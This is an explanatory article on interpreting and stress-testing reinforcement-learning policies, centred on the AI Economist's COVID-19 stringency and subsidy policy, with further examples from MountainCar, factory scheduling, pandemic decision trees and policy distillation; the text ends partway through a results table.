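# Interpretability and sensitivity analysis for policies learned by reinforcement learning

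## What is a learned policy, and how was the pandemic policy made?

Interpretability and sensitivity analysis are two ways to check a policy learned by reinforcement learning before anyone relies on it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and shifts towards the choices that earned higher scores. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Engineers have trained policies to play board games, control robots, set prices and dispatch taxis. In August 2021, a team led by researchers at the software company Salesforce published a policy that decides how strict US states' public health measures should be in a simulated COVID-19 pandemic. The team described it as interpretable and robust.

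### The parts of a learned policy

At each step, the policy takes in an observation and returns an action. In the pandemic case, the observation for a US state includes the number of infected residents and the unemployment rate, and the action is a level of strictness. The world then advances one step (here, one day), and the program receives a reward, a number that scores that day. A run from the first day to the last is called an episode.

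Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with distant ones usually counting for less. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, a reward a hundred days away counts for about 37% of one due now. The distinction matters a good deal in an epidemic. Closing restaurants costs output today and prevents deaths weeks later, so a rule that chased only tomorrow's reward would never close anything.

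Before training starts, the designers choose a policy class, which is the set of rules that training can produce. It might contain decision trees, or neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. The pandemic team chose log-linear policies, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the scores then become probabilities of choosing each action. Training sets the weights, which determine how much each input raises or lowers an action's score.

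A reinforcement learning policy learns by trial and error, and an online shop can run the trials on its own customers. Rawat describes a pricing project at the Chinese retailer Tmall that had no accurate simulator. It learned first from past pricing decisions and then ran for 15 to 30 days on live traffic. Nobody can experiment with lockdowns this way, so the pandemic policy learned inside a simulator, a computer model of the world that returns the next day's conditions and reward for any action. Many reinforcement learning methods treat the simulator as a black box, collecting samples of its output without using its equations. Any errors in the simulator therefore carry over into the policy. Once training ends, the developers freeze the weights, and both checks apply to the frozen policy.

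Economists and computer scientists use the words "policy" and "calibration" differently. For an economist, as Rawat notes, a policy is a rule that a government sets, such as a tax schedule, and it forms part of the environment in which everybody else makes choices. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the learner's decision rule. The pandemic case involves both, since the learned policy is a decision rule and the level of restrictions it outputs for Ohio on a given day is a public policy. In machine learning, "calibration" often means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Economists use it to mean setting a model's parameters so that its output fits recorded data, which is the sense that matters for a simulator.

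### Two separate questions about the same rule

A trained policy is worth checking partly because training may not have maximised the return. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms lack the convergence assurances of exact methods, are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on inferior policies without any diagnostic sign. Even a policy that is the best in the simulator may not be the best outside it.

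Interpreting a policy means working out what it does and why, including which inputs push it towards which actions, how strongly, and whether the pattern makes sense to someone who knows the subject. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the policy's performance changes when the analyst deliberately changes the assumptions, for example by making the virus respond less to restrictions than estimated from the data. Each such change is a perturbation, and a policy is robust over the range tested if it keeps performing well.

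Interpretability and robustness are separate properties of a policy. A rule that closes schools whenever infections pass 1% of the population is easy to understand, but it may still fail badly if the disease spreads faster than the simulator assumed. A large neural network could perform well across a wide range of infection rates even if nobody could say which of its inputs mattered. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, the post that accompanied the pandemic research, lists them as separate requirements for AI policy design: performance should survive differences between simulation and reality, and the causal factors behind decisions should be explainable. The list also includes a requirement that policies be simple and consistent enough to apply in practice.

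### From taxes to a pandemic

The pandemic policy came out of the AI Economist project, which first studied income tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes small artificial economies in which four or ten simulated people gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses, while a simulated government set tax rates. Both the people and the government learned by reinforcement learning. In one layout with four people, one measure of social welfare was 8% higher under the learned taxes than under taxes set by a well-known formula from tax theory.

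In that work, neural networks represented both the people and the government, and the economies were invented. Zheng and colleagues say the environments were too complex for them to explain the resulting tax schedules intuitively. They call the results a first step, not ready for use as real public policy. They ask that future work calibrate simulations to real data and learn policies that people can explain and that still work where reality differs from the simulation.

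Alex Trott, Sunil Srinivasa, Stephan Zheng and two co-authors addressed that list in a study of COVID-19. They fitted a simulator to US records, replaced the neural networks with much simpler log-linear policies, and tested whether the results were robust to errors in the simulator. The set-up has 52 actors of two kinds.

| | State-level actors (50 states and the District of Columbia) | Federal actor |
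| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes | Its own counts of susceptible, infected, recovered, vaccinated and dead; unemployment; economic output; its stringency now and 29 days ago; the current subsidy | The same quantities for all 51 at once |
| Chooses | A stringency level from 1 to 10 | One of 20 subsidy levels, from $0 to about $55 per person per day |
| May change its choice | Once every 28 days | Once every 90 days |
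| Tries to raise | Social welfare in its own jurisdiction | National social welfare, after the cost of borrowing |

The stringency level combines all of a state's restrictions into one number. The team based it on an index from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of what governments did and when, and divided that index into ten levels. Subsidies are direct payments to residents, and the highest subsidy level is roughly $20,000 per person per year.

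The simulator limits how often an actor may change its choice because real governments can't change their restrictions every day. After a state changes its level, it must wait 28 days before changing it again. Simulated time starts on 22 March 2020. Training episodes ran for 540 days, but the real data for comparison ended on 30 April 2021, day 404. In those 404 days, a state could change its level about fifteen times at most, and the federal actor could set its subsidy five times.

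### How the simulator spreads the disease

Each state has its own epidemic, which follows the SIR model, a standard scheme from the 1920s that sorts a population into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). The team added a vaccinated group ($V$). For a state with $n$ residents, the daily bookkeeping is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t \frac{S_{t-1} I_{t-1}}{n} - \Delta V_t$$

$$I_t = I_{t-1} + \beta_t \frac{S_{t-1} I_{t-1}}{n} - \frac{I_{t-1}}{14}$$

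$$R_t = R_{t-1} + \frac{I_{t-1}}{14}, \qquad D_t = 0.02\, R_t$$

The middle term of the second line is the number of new infections. It grows with the number of people who can pass the virus on, the share who can still catch it, and the transmission rate $\beta_t$. One fourteenth of the infected leave that group each day. By convention, the "recovered" include the dead, $D$, which is set at 2% of the recovered. The second line implies that an outbreak shrinks when $\beta_t$ times the susceptible share of the population is below 1/14, or about 0.07.

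Government comes in through the transmission rate alone:

$$\beta_t = \beta^{\sigma} \cdot \sigma_{t-29} + \beta^{0}$$

Here $\sigma_{t-29}$ is the stringency level 29 days earlier, $\beta^{0}$ is a constant, and $\beta^{\sigma}$ is the slope, the change in transmission for each additional level. A negative slope means that stricter measures lower transmission. Both the constant and the slope vary by state, but the fitting procedure kept them fairly similar across states to avoid fitting noise in any one state's data. The model uses a 29-day delay because the correlation between stringency and transmission was strongest at that delay.

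Under the 28-day rule, a state that tightens on day 0 can change its level again on day 28, but this delay means the first change does not affect transmission until day 29. The policy therefore has to act on conditions that its earlier choices have not yet affected, which is presumably why the observation includes the stringency level from 29 days ago as well as today's.

Vaccines arrive after 12 January 2021 at 3,000 a day per million residents, enough to cover about a third of the population by the end of April. In the model, they go only to susceptible people and give complete protection.

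To calibrate the simulator, the team needed daily transmission rates, which nobody had recorded, so it ran the equations backwards from Johns Hopkins University's data on daily cumulative deaths. Suppose a state's total deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,020 in a day. If deaths are 2% of the recovered group, that group grew from 50,000 to 51,000. The 1,000 people who moved were one fourteenth of the infected, so 14,000 people were infected. Repeating this for every day shows how the infected group changed, which gives the transmission rate. A regression of those rates on past stringency then gives the slope and the constant. All these estimates therefore depend on the death counts and on the two fixed values, 2% and 14 days, which the simulator applies to every state.

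The simulator's parameters were fitted to data through November 2020, with December held back for tuning. Robustness depends partly on how closely the simulator matched what actually happened in 2021.

### Jobs, output and welfare

Restrictions also cost jobs. The simulator computes unemployment from the history of changes in stringency, $\Delta\sigma$, using several filters that forget the past at different speeds:

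$$\tilde U^{k}_t = \sum_{t'=t-L}^{t} e^{(t'-t)/\lambda_k}\, \Delta\sigma_{t'}, \qquad U_t = \mathrm{softplus}\Big(\sum_k w_k \tilde U^{k}_t\Big) + U^{0}$$

A change made today enters each filter at full strength and then fades, within days if $\lambda_k$ is small and over months if it is large. The fitted weights $w_k$, which belong to the simulator and not the policy, combine the filters for each state. Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the extra unemployment positive, and $U^0$ is the state's normal unemployment. The team fitted this part of the simulator to monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

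Two features of the equation affect what a policy can gain. Tightening restrictions raises unemployment immediately but affects transmission only after 29 days. Unemployment also responds to changes in stringency rather than its level, so the extra unemployment fades if a state tightens restrictions and then holds them constant.

The simulator calculates each state's economic output from employment. It subtracts the dead and a tenth of the infected from the population, counts 60% of the rest as working age, and removes the unemployed. Each remaining worker produces $320.81 a day, a figure that reproduces US output in 2019 at normal employment. The simulator then adds federal subsidies to the state's output. For the national total, it adds up the states' totals and subtracts the subsidies multiplied by a borrowing cost of at least one dollar per dollar paid.

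Social welfare combines two indices:

$$F = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)E$$

The health index $H$ falls with each new death. The economic index $E$ rises with output, at a diminishing rate. If $x$ is output as a share of its pre-pandemic level, the team's formula for $E$ reduces to $2 - 1/x$ before rescaling. A fall from 100% to 90% of normal output then lowers the index by 0.11 points, and a further fall to 80% lowers it by 0.14. Because of this curve, a subsidy that lifts a state from 90% back to 100% reduces the effect of the next ten-point fall in output by about a fifth, so the state has less reason to avoid strict measures.

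Both indices are rescaled so that a state kept fully open throughout scores $H=0$ and $E=1$, and a state kept fully closed throughout scores $H=1$ and $E=0$.

 The weight $\alpha$ says how much an actor cares about health relative to the economy, and no government publishes such a number. The team inferred it from what governments did. For each actor it placed the outcome of the real restrictions on an assumed curve of best possible trade-offs, $E = (1-H)^{x}$, with the exponent $x$ (a new quantity, unrelated to output) chosen so that the curve passes through that outcome. It then took the $\alpha$ for which the real outcome is the best point on the curve. Setting the slope to zero gives

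$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = x\,(1-H)^{x-1}$$

For example, if a state had ended up at $H=0.5$ and $E=0.7$, then $x$ would be about 0.51 and $\alpha$ about 0.42. The procedure favours the governments, since it assigns each one the priorities under which its own choices look best. It also assumes that governments were maximising this formula. The team says that future users should state their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

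### Training on two levels

The daily reward is the day's contribution to $F$. Each state's actor begins by choosing stringency more or less at random, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that choices followed by a higher return become more probable. All 51 state-level actors share one set of weights, apart from an offset for each state, so an episode in Texas also improves Vermont's rule.

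The federal actor makes this harder because how strict a state should be depends on its subsidy, and the subsidy worth paying depends on how states respond. When both sides learn at once, the best choice for each keeps changing. The federal actor might try a generous subsidy, see no change because the states haven't yet learned to respond, and abandon a subsidy that would have worked later. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with taxes. They attributed the instability to how far the simulated people were from behaving optimally under the current taxes at each point in training.

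Their remedy, which the pandemic team reused, is to let one side learn first. Early in training, the federal actor sets subsidies almost at random, so the states meet every kind of subsidy, from generous to stingy, and learn a suitable response to each. Once they have, the federal actor gradually stops acting at random and starts to optimise. The developers control this through entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and a bonus for high entropy keeps the choices random until the developers reduce it. The tax work also phased in labour costs and taxes, so that the simulated people would not give up on working before they had learned to earn anything.

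This staging makes training workable, but it does not guarantee that the final pair of policies is the best available. The team trained the whole system ten times from different random starting points and reported averages.

### What the policy achieved in simulation

The baseline for comparison is the set of restrictions and subsidies that governments actually adopted. The team ran these through the same simulator and scored the outcome. The gain over baseline is the difference between this score and the learned policy's score.

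Under the learned policies, social welfare was 4.7% higher for the federal actor and rose for 33 of the 51 state-level actors. The learned policy imposed stricter measures at the start of the pandemic than the real ones and relaxed them sooner. Simulated deaths were considerably lower. Unemployment rose higher early on and recovered faster, but its average over the whole period was higher than under the real measures.

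The learned federal policy differs most from the real one in its subsidies. It paid out about $35 billion on average, compared with about $630 billion in actual direct payments. The team attributes the federal gain to a better balance between deaths and unemployment and to this near-absence of payments, but gives no separate figure for either. The second source depends heavily on the simulator's accounting. In the national accounts, a subsidy dollar first counts as output of the state that receives it, and the simulator then subtracts what the dollar cost to borrow. The federal actor therefore loses only the amount by which that cost exceeds a dollar, and the payment is worth this loss only if it leads a state to be stricter. For the state, the same dollar is pure income. Removing most of the $630 billion therefore raises the federal score and lowers the states' scores, which partly explains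 why 18 states did not gain.

The 4.7% is a percentage of $F$, a blend of two rescaled indices, and does not translate directly into lives or dollars. It depends on the inferred values of $\alpha$; the team also trained policies under other priorities. The learned policy trained in a simulator that already contained information about the virus and the labour market that emerged later in 2020, which no governor had in March. The team defends this as a stand-in for the scientific estimates and experience that a real government could draw on. That seems fair for a demonstration of the method, but the hindsight makes the figure a poor measure of how much better a government could have done at the time.

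### A proof of concept

The team called the work a proof of concept and wrote that it does not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking. Salesforce went further in its post, describing the simulations as "not designed to inform, evaluate, or develop real-world policy".

Before publication, the company commissioned an ethical and human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, an outside consultancy. Several of the risks it lists involve people trusting the simulation too much. The consultants warned that a "veneer of precision and objectivity" could lead officials to adopt outputs without external review or real-world tests. They also warned that officials might adjust parameters until the simulator favoured the measures they already wanted, and that others might apply the code to another country or a later disease without suitable data.

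Salesforce responded by leaving interactive controls out of its public demonstration so that visitors could not tune the trade-offs. It asked anyone who wanted the simulation code to give their name, affiliation and intended use, and to agree to a code of conduct. It also published a "simulation card" listing data sources, assumptions and limitations. Public development has since stopped. The repository for the project's simulation framework, *Foundation + AI Economist*, has been read-only since Salesforce archived it on 6 November 2023.

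## What do the weights of a simple policy say?

The pandemic team chose log-linear policies so that people could inspect the learned rule directly. The rule has ten weights for each input, one per stringency level. A statement such as "the policy tightens restrictions when infections rise" summarises ten weights, and working out when it is correct takes some algebra.

### From weights to odds

Let $o_k$ be the value of input $k$, $W_{kj}$ its weight for action $j$, and $b_j$ the bias, a constant added to that action's score. To turn scores into probabilities, the policy takes the exponential of each score, which makes them all positive, and divides by the total:

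$$\pi(j \mid o) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k o_k W_{kj} + b_j\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(\sum_k o_k W_{km} + b_m\right)}$$

Statisticians call this form multinomial logistic regression, and machine learning papers often call it softmax regression.

All actions share the same denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. What remains is the odds of action $j$ against action $j'$:

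$$\frac{\pi(j \mid o)}{\pi(j' \mid o)} = \exp\left(\sum_k o_k\,(W_{kj}-W_{kj'}) + b_j - b_{j'}\right)$$

If input $k$ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed, the exponent changes by $W_{kj}-W_{kj'}$, so the odds are multiplied by $\exp(W_{kj}-W_{kj'})$. For example, if the infection input has a weight of 0.5 for level 6 and 0.2 for level 5, raising it by one unit multiplies the odds of level 6 against level 5 by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, whatever the other inputs are.

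This result depends only on the differences between weights. If level 7 has a weight of 0.9, a one-unit increase in the input shifts the odds from level 6 to level 7, even though level 6's weight of 0.5 is positive. Adding the same number to all ten weights of an input changes none of these differences, so two policies with different weights can behave identically.

Sometimes the odds formula reduces a table of weights to a single line. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, trained a softmax regression to imitate a more complex policy for trading a financial asset. At each step the policy buys one unit, sells one unit short or does nothing. Two inputs stood out: the quantity that buyers are bidding for at the best price, and the quantity that sellers are offering. Their weights were close in size and opposite in sign, and the signs were reversed between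 buying and selling. If the weights are $w$ and $-w$ for buying and $-w$ and $w$ for selling, the logarithm of the odds of buying against selling is

$$2w\,(\text{bid quantity} - \text{ask quantity})$$

plus whatever the biases and the other inputs add. When those additions are small, the policy buys if there is more demand than supply and sells if there is less. A trader can judge that rule at once, and Dispoto and colleagues note that it is profitable only if trading costs nothing.

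The same method gave a vaguer interpretation in a driving task with 50 possible actions. Dispoto et al. could only suggest that high weights on position "can be associated with" pushing the car left to build momentum. With 50 weights per input, it is hard to tell whether such an explanation is correct or only plausible.

### From odds to the expected level

Stringency levels are ordered, so the natural summary of ten probabilities is the expected level, $E[j] = \sum_j j\,\pi(j \mid o)$. To see how it responds to an input, start with the response of a single probability. Differentiating the formula for $\pi$ gives

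$$\frac{\partial \pi(j\mid o)}{\partial o_k} = \pi(j\mid o)\,\big(W_{kj} - \bar W_k\big), \qquad \bar W_k = \sum_m \pi(m\mid o)\, W_{km}$$

Here $\bar W_k$ is the average weight of the input, with each action counted according to its current probability. An action becomes more likely only if its weight is above that average, so a positive weight alone guarantees nothing. Multiplying by the level and adding up over all levels gives the slope of the expected level:

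$$\frac{\partial E[j]}{\partial o_k} = \sum_j j\,\pi(j\mid o)\,\big(W_{kj}-\bar W_k\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(j,\, W_{kj}\big)$$

This is the covariance, under the policy, of the level and its weight. It is positive if higher levels tend to have higher weights among the levels that the policy is currently likely to choose. The probability of each level depends on all the inputs and biases, so the same weights have different effects in different situations.

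For example, a policy with three levels, one input and no biases could have weights of −1, 0 and 1 for levels 1, 2 and 3.

| Input | Probability of level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Odds of 3 against 1 | Expected level | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 7.4 | 2.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 54.6 | 2.85 | 0.16 |

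Each unit of input multiplies the odds of level 3 against level 1 by the same factor, $e^2$ or about 7.4. The expected level rises by 0.58 with the first unit but by only 0.28 with the second, because most of the probability is already on level 3, the highest level.

A bias has a similar effect. If level 3 has a bias of 3, the expected level is already 2.86 at input 0, and one unit of input raises it only to 2.97. This change is less than a fifth of the response in the table, although the weights are identical. In the pandemic policy, all states share the same weights but each has its own biases, so two states can react quite differently to the same rise in infections.

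The direction of the response can also change, because training doesn't force the weights to rise steadily from level 1 to level 10. With three levels and weights of 0, 1 and 0, for example, the covariance would equal the probability of level 2 times $(2 - E[j])$. A higher input would then raise the expected stringency level when it is below 2 and lower it when it is above 2. The summary "this input raises stringency" is therefore safe only if the weights rise with the level throughout, or if someone has checked the slope across the situations that matter.

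### Units and ranges

Comparing two inputs raises another difficulty, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of its input. A good illustration comes from MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The policy observes the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. Action 0 accelerates left, action 1 does nothing and action 2 accelerates right. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted a linear policy to the choices of a trained neural network and printed its three scores in full:

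$$y_0 = 0.969\,x - 30.830\,v + 0.575$$

$$y_1 = -0.205\,x + 22.592\,v - 0.630$$

$$y_2 = -0.763\,x + 8.237\,v + 0.054$$

This policy always takes the action with the highest score, so it involves no probabilities. A small change in an input has no effect until one score overtakes another, and the weights determine where that happens. Differences between scores are still what count. For right against left,

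$$y_2 - y_0 = -1.732\,x + 39.067\,v - 0.521$$

The weight on velocity is more than 22 times the weight on position, but this ratio overstates how much more velocity matters, because velocity varies over a much smaller range. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation, position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Across its full range, position can change the difference by $1.732 \times 1.8$, or about 3.1, and velocity can change it by $39.067 \times 0.14$, or about 5.5, which is about 1.8 times as much. If velocity were expressed in hundredths of the present unit, its weight would shrink to 0.39, below that of position, and the car would behave exactly as before.

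The difference also explains how the car gets out of the valley. The positive weight on velocity makes the policy tend to push the way the car is already moving, which builds up speed. The negative weight on position shifts the policy away from pushing right as the car nears the flag on the right, but this makes sense for a car at rest. With $v = 0$, the policy pushes left if the car is to the right of about −0.30 and right if it is to the left of that point. The bottom of the valley is at about −0.52, so a stationary car is pushed downhill except on the short stretch between those two points.

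Comparing only left and right leaves out the third action, doing nothing. Pushing right (action 2) has a positive weight on velocity, 8.237, but doing nothing has a larger one, 22.592. At position 0, the policy therefore stops pushing right and does nothing once velocity exceeds about 0.048. Under the task's equations of motion, a car with that speed can roll to the flag unaided.

Analysts can avoid the unit problem by standardising each input (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before training, as Dispoto and colleagues did in a pole-balancing task. Each weight then gives the response to a typical variation in its input. What counts as typical still depends on the data, as does the appropriate range for a comparison that multiplies each weight by its input's range. The infected share of a state's population could range from 0 to 100%, but it stays near the bottom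 of that range even in a severe wave. Multiplying its weight by the full range would greatly exaggerate its influence.

Another option is to choose inputs that are already comparable. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learned short programs that pick a rule of thumb for ordering jobs in a factory. The inputs are ratios and measures of balance, such as the share of machines that are free. In one program, the first test adds up five weighted inputs and, if the total is positive, gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. Hu and colleagues argue that people can read each input's importance directly from the program. With inputs on similar scales, that is a reasonable first approximation. But in this example, the second test applies only when the first fails, so its weights matter only in those situations.

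### What the pandemic team read from its weights

The published interpretation of the pandemic policy is mostly what an epidemiologist would hope for. The learned weights favour higher stringency when a state has more susceptible and infected people, and lower stringency when more people have recovered or been vaccinated. Both patterns fit the simulator's equation for new infections. The team also reported that well-performing policies respond strongly to recoveries and vaccinations. That claim about strength, unlike the claims about direction, depends on the units and ranges of the inputs.

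The biases differ by state, so under identical conditions the policy tends to be stricter in some states than in others. The reason is not clear from the biases alone. States differ in the priority on health that the team inferred from their past decisions, and in how much restrictions reduce transmission and employment. Training could adjust a state's biases in response to any of these differences. To find out why the policy treats two neighbouring states differently, an official would have to retrain it with one of the differences removed.

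The most useful finding is that the weights on time, which is also an input, push the policy towards lower stringency as the pandemic goes on. If two days have the same infections, vaccinations and unemployment, the policy is less strict on the later one. The team noticed this when inspecting the weights and suggested making the policy rely less on time.

That suggestion is sound, because the date does not make a virus less dangerous. At least two features of the simulator could have led the policy to loosen restrictions as the date advances. Vaccines always arrive on 12 January 2021, day 296 of the simulation, so in training a late date means that vaccinations are coming or under way. Training episodes also stop on day 540. Because of the 29-day delay, a state that loosens restrictions in the last four weeks gains jobs, while any extra infections come after the episode ends. The weights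 show the drift towards lower stringency, but not which of these features, if either, caused it.

In a real pandemic, a rule with this drift could fail badly. If a more contagious variant appeared late, or vaccines came six months behind schedule, the policy would still lean towards relaxing. Its response to infections might be strong enough to compensate, but it would be unsafe to rely on that. The problem is visible in the weights, but it would not show up in the social welfare score as long as every test used the same calendar, since relaxing on schedule may be a good choice in that one simulated history.

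The policy may still rely on time even if the designers delete the time input and retrain, or penalise large weights on it during training. Two other inputs, the numbers of recovered and vaccinated people, never fall in the simulator, so the policy could partly reconstruct the date from them. After retraining, the designers would need to compare its choices early and late in the pandemic, as well as check that the time weights had gone.

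### A response is not an effect

All the readings so far describe what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed. That is often impossible in the pandemic simulator. The four population groups always add up to the same total, so one more infected person means one fewer person in another group.

Suppose that, in some situation, the expected level rises by 0.5 for each percentage point of the population that is infected and by 0.1 for each point that is susceptible. These numbers are invented, but their signs match the published interpretation. If 1% of the population catches the virus, the infected share rises by one point and the susceptible share falls by one point, so the expected level rises by $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. With vaccination, both changes lower the expected level, because the policy relaxes when more people are vaccinated and when fewer are susceptible.

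The factory program has the same complication. Its first test gives the share of free machines a weight of −0.84 and the share of available operations a weight of 1.20. On its own, a larger share of free machines counts against the "most work remaining" rule. But if both shares rise by 0.1, they add −0.084 and 0.120 to the total, and the net change of 0.036 slightly favours the rule.

This problem also affects methods that explain policies by hiding some of their inputs. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, warn that naive masking can create states unlike any the policy encounters, which makes the explanations unreliable. Their method averages over states that the policy visits and that match the visible inputs. For the pandemic policy, such an average would let the susceptible share vary with the infected share as it does in the simulation, whereas the weight on the infected share measures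 its effect with the susceptible share held fixed. The two numbers can therefore differ without either being wrong.

A larger limitation of the weights is that they show how the policy responds to conditions but not how its actions affect them. They meet Salesforce's requirement of explainable decisions in a narrow sense, because anyone can change the infection input and calculate how the probabilities change. The positive weight on infections means that the policy tightens when infections are high. Whether tightening brings infections down depends on the simulator's slope $\beta^\sigma$, which is not part of the policy.

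When a state tightens its measures, the policy sees higher unemployment the next day. After the 29-day delay, the infected group shrinks, which favours relaxing, but more people remain susceptible and fewer have recovered than without the measures, which both favour staying strict. The state's next decision depends on all these changes together. Someone looking only at the record of the run might find that strict periods precede low infections and conclude that the policy tightens when infections are low, which is the opposite of its rule.

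To estimate the effect of tightening restrictions, an analyst can run the simulator twice from the same day, changing only that decision, and compare deaths and unemployment afterwards. The analyst can keep later measures the same in both runs to isolate the decision, or let the policy react in each run, which includes the effects of its later corrections. Either way, the result depends on the simulator, including its estimate of how much restrictions reduce transmission.

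## What can be read when the policy is a neural network?

In a log-linear policy, one weight connects one input to one action. A neural network places hidden units between them. In the most common design, each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result on only if it is positive. With a single layer of such units, the score of action $j$ is

$$y_j = \sum_h V_{hj}\,\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k W_{kh}\,o_k + c_h\Big) + b_j$$

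where $W$ holds the weights from inputs to units, $V$ holds the weights from units to actions, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. The effect of input $k$ on that score is

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial o_k} = \sum_{\text{active } h} W_{kh} V_{hj}$$

A unit is active if its sum is positive. The weight $W_{kh}$ therefore matters only while its unit is active, and even then its effect depends on the weights in later layers.

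Suppose a network has one input, the infected share $x$ in per cent, and two hidden units, $\max(0, x-1)$ and $\max(0, x-3)$. The score of the strictest level is twice the first unit minus three times the second. Below 1%, a rise in infections does not affect the score. Between 1% and 3%, each extra percentage point adds 2 to the score, and above 3% each extra point subtracts 1. The weight on $x$ is 1 in both units, so a reader cannot tell from these weights that the response reverses. With two units, a reader can work out the slopes by hand, but a network of ordinary size has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to list, each with its own slopes.

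Researchers have responded by training a readable policy instead of a network, training a readable policy to imitate the network, or explaining the network's decisions one at a time.

### Learning a readable rule from the start

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque one. The directly learned policies take forms such as rules, decision trees, equations and programs. The largest group, of 20 works, uses hierarchical policies, in which a top-level rule chooses among lower-level ones. Researchers developed that design mainly to improve performance, and only 12 of the 20 works aim at interpretability.

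An early example, also about the pandemic, is *Interpretable AI for policy-making in pandemics* (Custode and Iacca, 2022), which evolved decision trees in PandemicSimulator, a Sony AI program that simulates 1,000 people. The policies choose among five stages of restrictions, from 0 (none) to 4, and do not include subsidies. The reward penalises strict measures and critically ill patients beyond hospital capacity.

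Each candidate tree began as a random list of integers, which a grammar translated into nested if-then-else conditions without actions. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the return of each action, then chose a stage as the action at each end point of the tree. A mutated tree replaced its parent only if it scored better. Custode and Iacca ran this process ten times, each with 45 trees over 50 generations.

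The best trees from the ten runs had average test returns between −2.43 and −1.11, where zero would be perfect. Two of these trees contained only one condition and still reached −1.45. The neural network policy from the simulator's creators scored about −5, although Custode and Iacca estimated that figure from a published plot because the model was not public. In 30 further episodes, their best tree also outperformed eight hand-written policies and approximations of the Italian and Swedish measures.

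The whole of that best tree fits in three lines:

- If more than 90% of people have never been infected and there are no known infections, apply stage 0.
- If more than 90% have never been infected and there is at least one known infection, apply stage 3.
- Otherwise, apply stage 2.

A rule this short can be checked against its score. Custode and Iacca define the infection input as a count since the start of the simulation, which can never return to zero, so the tree should never fully reopen after the first known case. But their reward formula penalizes each day at stage $l$ by $0.1 \times (l/5)^{1.5}$, which is about 0.025 for stage 2 and 0.046 for stage 3. A total loss of 1.11 over 100 days therefore allows at most 44 days of restrictions on average. Either the first known case usually arrives in the second half of the episode, or the count does fall back to zero when an outbreak ends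 and the tree reopens. These would be very different public policies, but the tree looks the same in both cases, so reading it correctly also requires knowing exactly how the simulator computes its inputs.

Custode and Iacca suggest that a tiny tree may outperform a network because networks are harder to train and can get stuck on inferior solutions. Hu and colleagues' factory scheduling programs support the idea that readable policies can perform well. With only 100 training episodes, these programs outperformed standard scheduling rules and several neural network methods. An outer search changes the program's structure and an inner search tunes its numbers, so the method needs no network to imitate.

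### Distilling a network

Sometimes a network already exists, or direct training of a readable policy fails. Distillation then trains a simple policy, the student, to imitate the network, the teacher. Kohler and colleagues, who produced the linear MountainCar policy this way, describe the standard loop:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator, and the program records each state it visits and the action it takes there.
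2. The program fits the student to these pairs of states and actions.
3. The student acts in the simulator, makes mistakes, and reaches states that the teacher never visited.
4. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken.
5. The program adds the new pairs to the old ones, refits the student and returns to step 3.

Stopping after step 2 is called behaviour cloning, and the full loop is called DAgger. Behaviour cloning can leave the student with no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose a teacher policy for managing a pandemic always tightens restrictions early, so infections never pass 1%. A student that tightens slightly late may face 3%, a level that never appears in its training data. Its next choice is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

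These errors add up quickly. A student that makes a mistake on 1% of the teacher's states makes one wrong choice in 100 steps on average if it always recovers at once, and about 37 if it never recovers after its first mistake. Step 4 gives the student examples of how to recover. Kohler and colleagues found that cloned students earned lower rewards than DAgger students on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and they give this as the probable reason.

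The Q-DAgger variant also weights each state by the difference between the teacher's expected return and the return after the worst possible action, so training focuses on states where a mistake can greatly reduce the return. It did best on the Atari games in Kohler and colleagues' tests, but it only works with teachers that estimate the value of every action.

The loss from distillation varies greatly between tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points that each specify an action).

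| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

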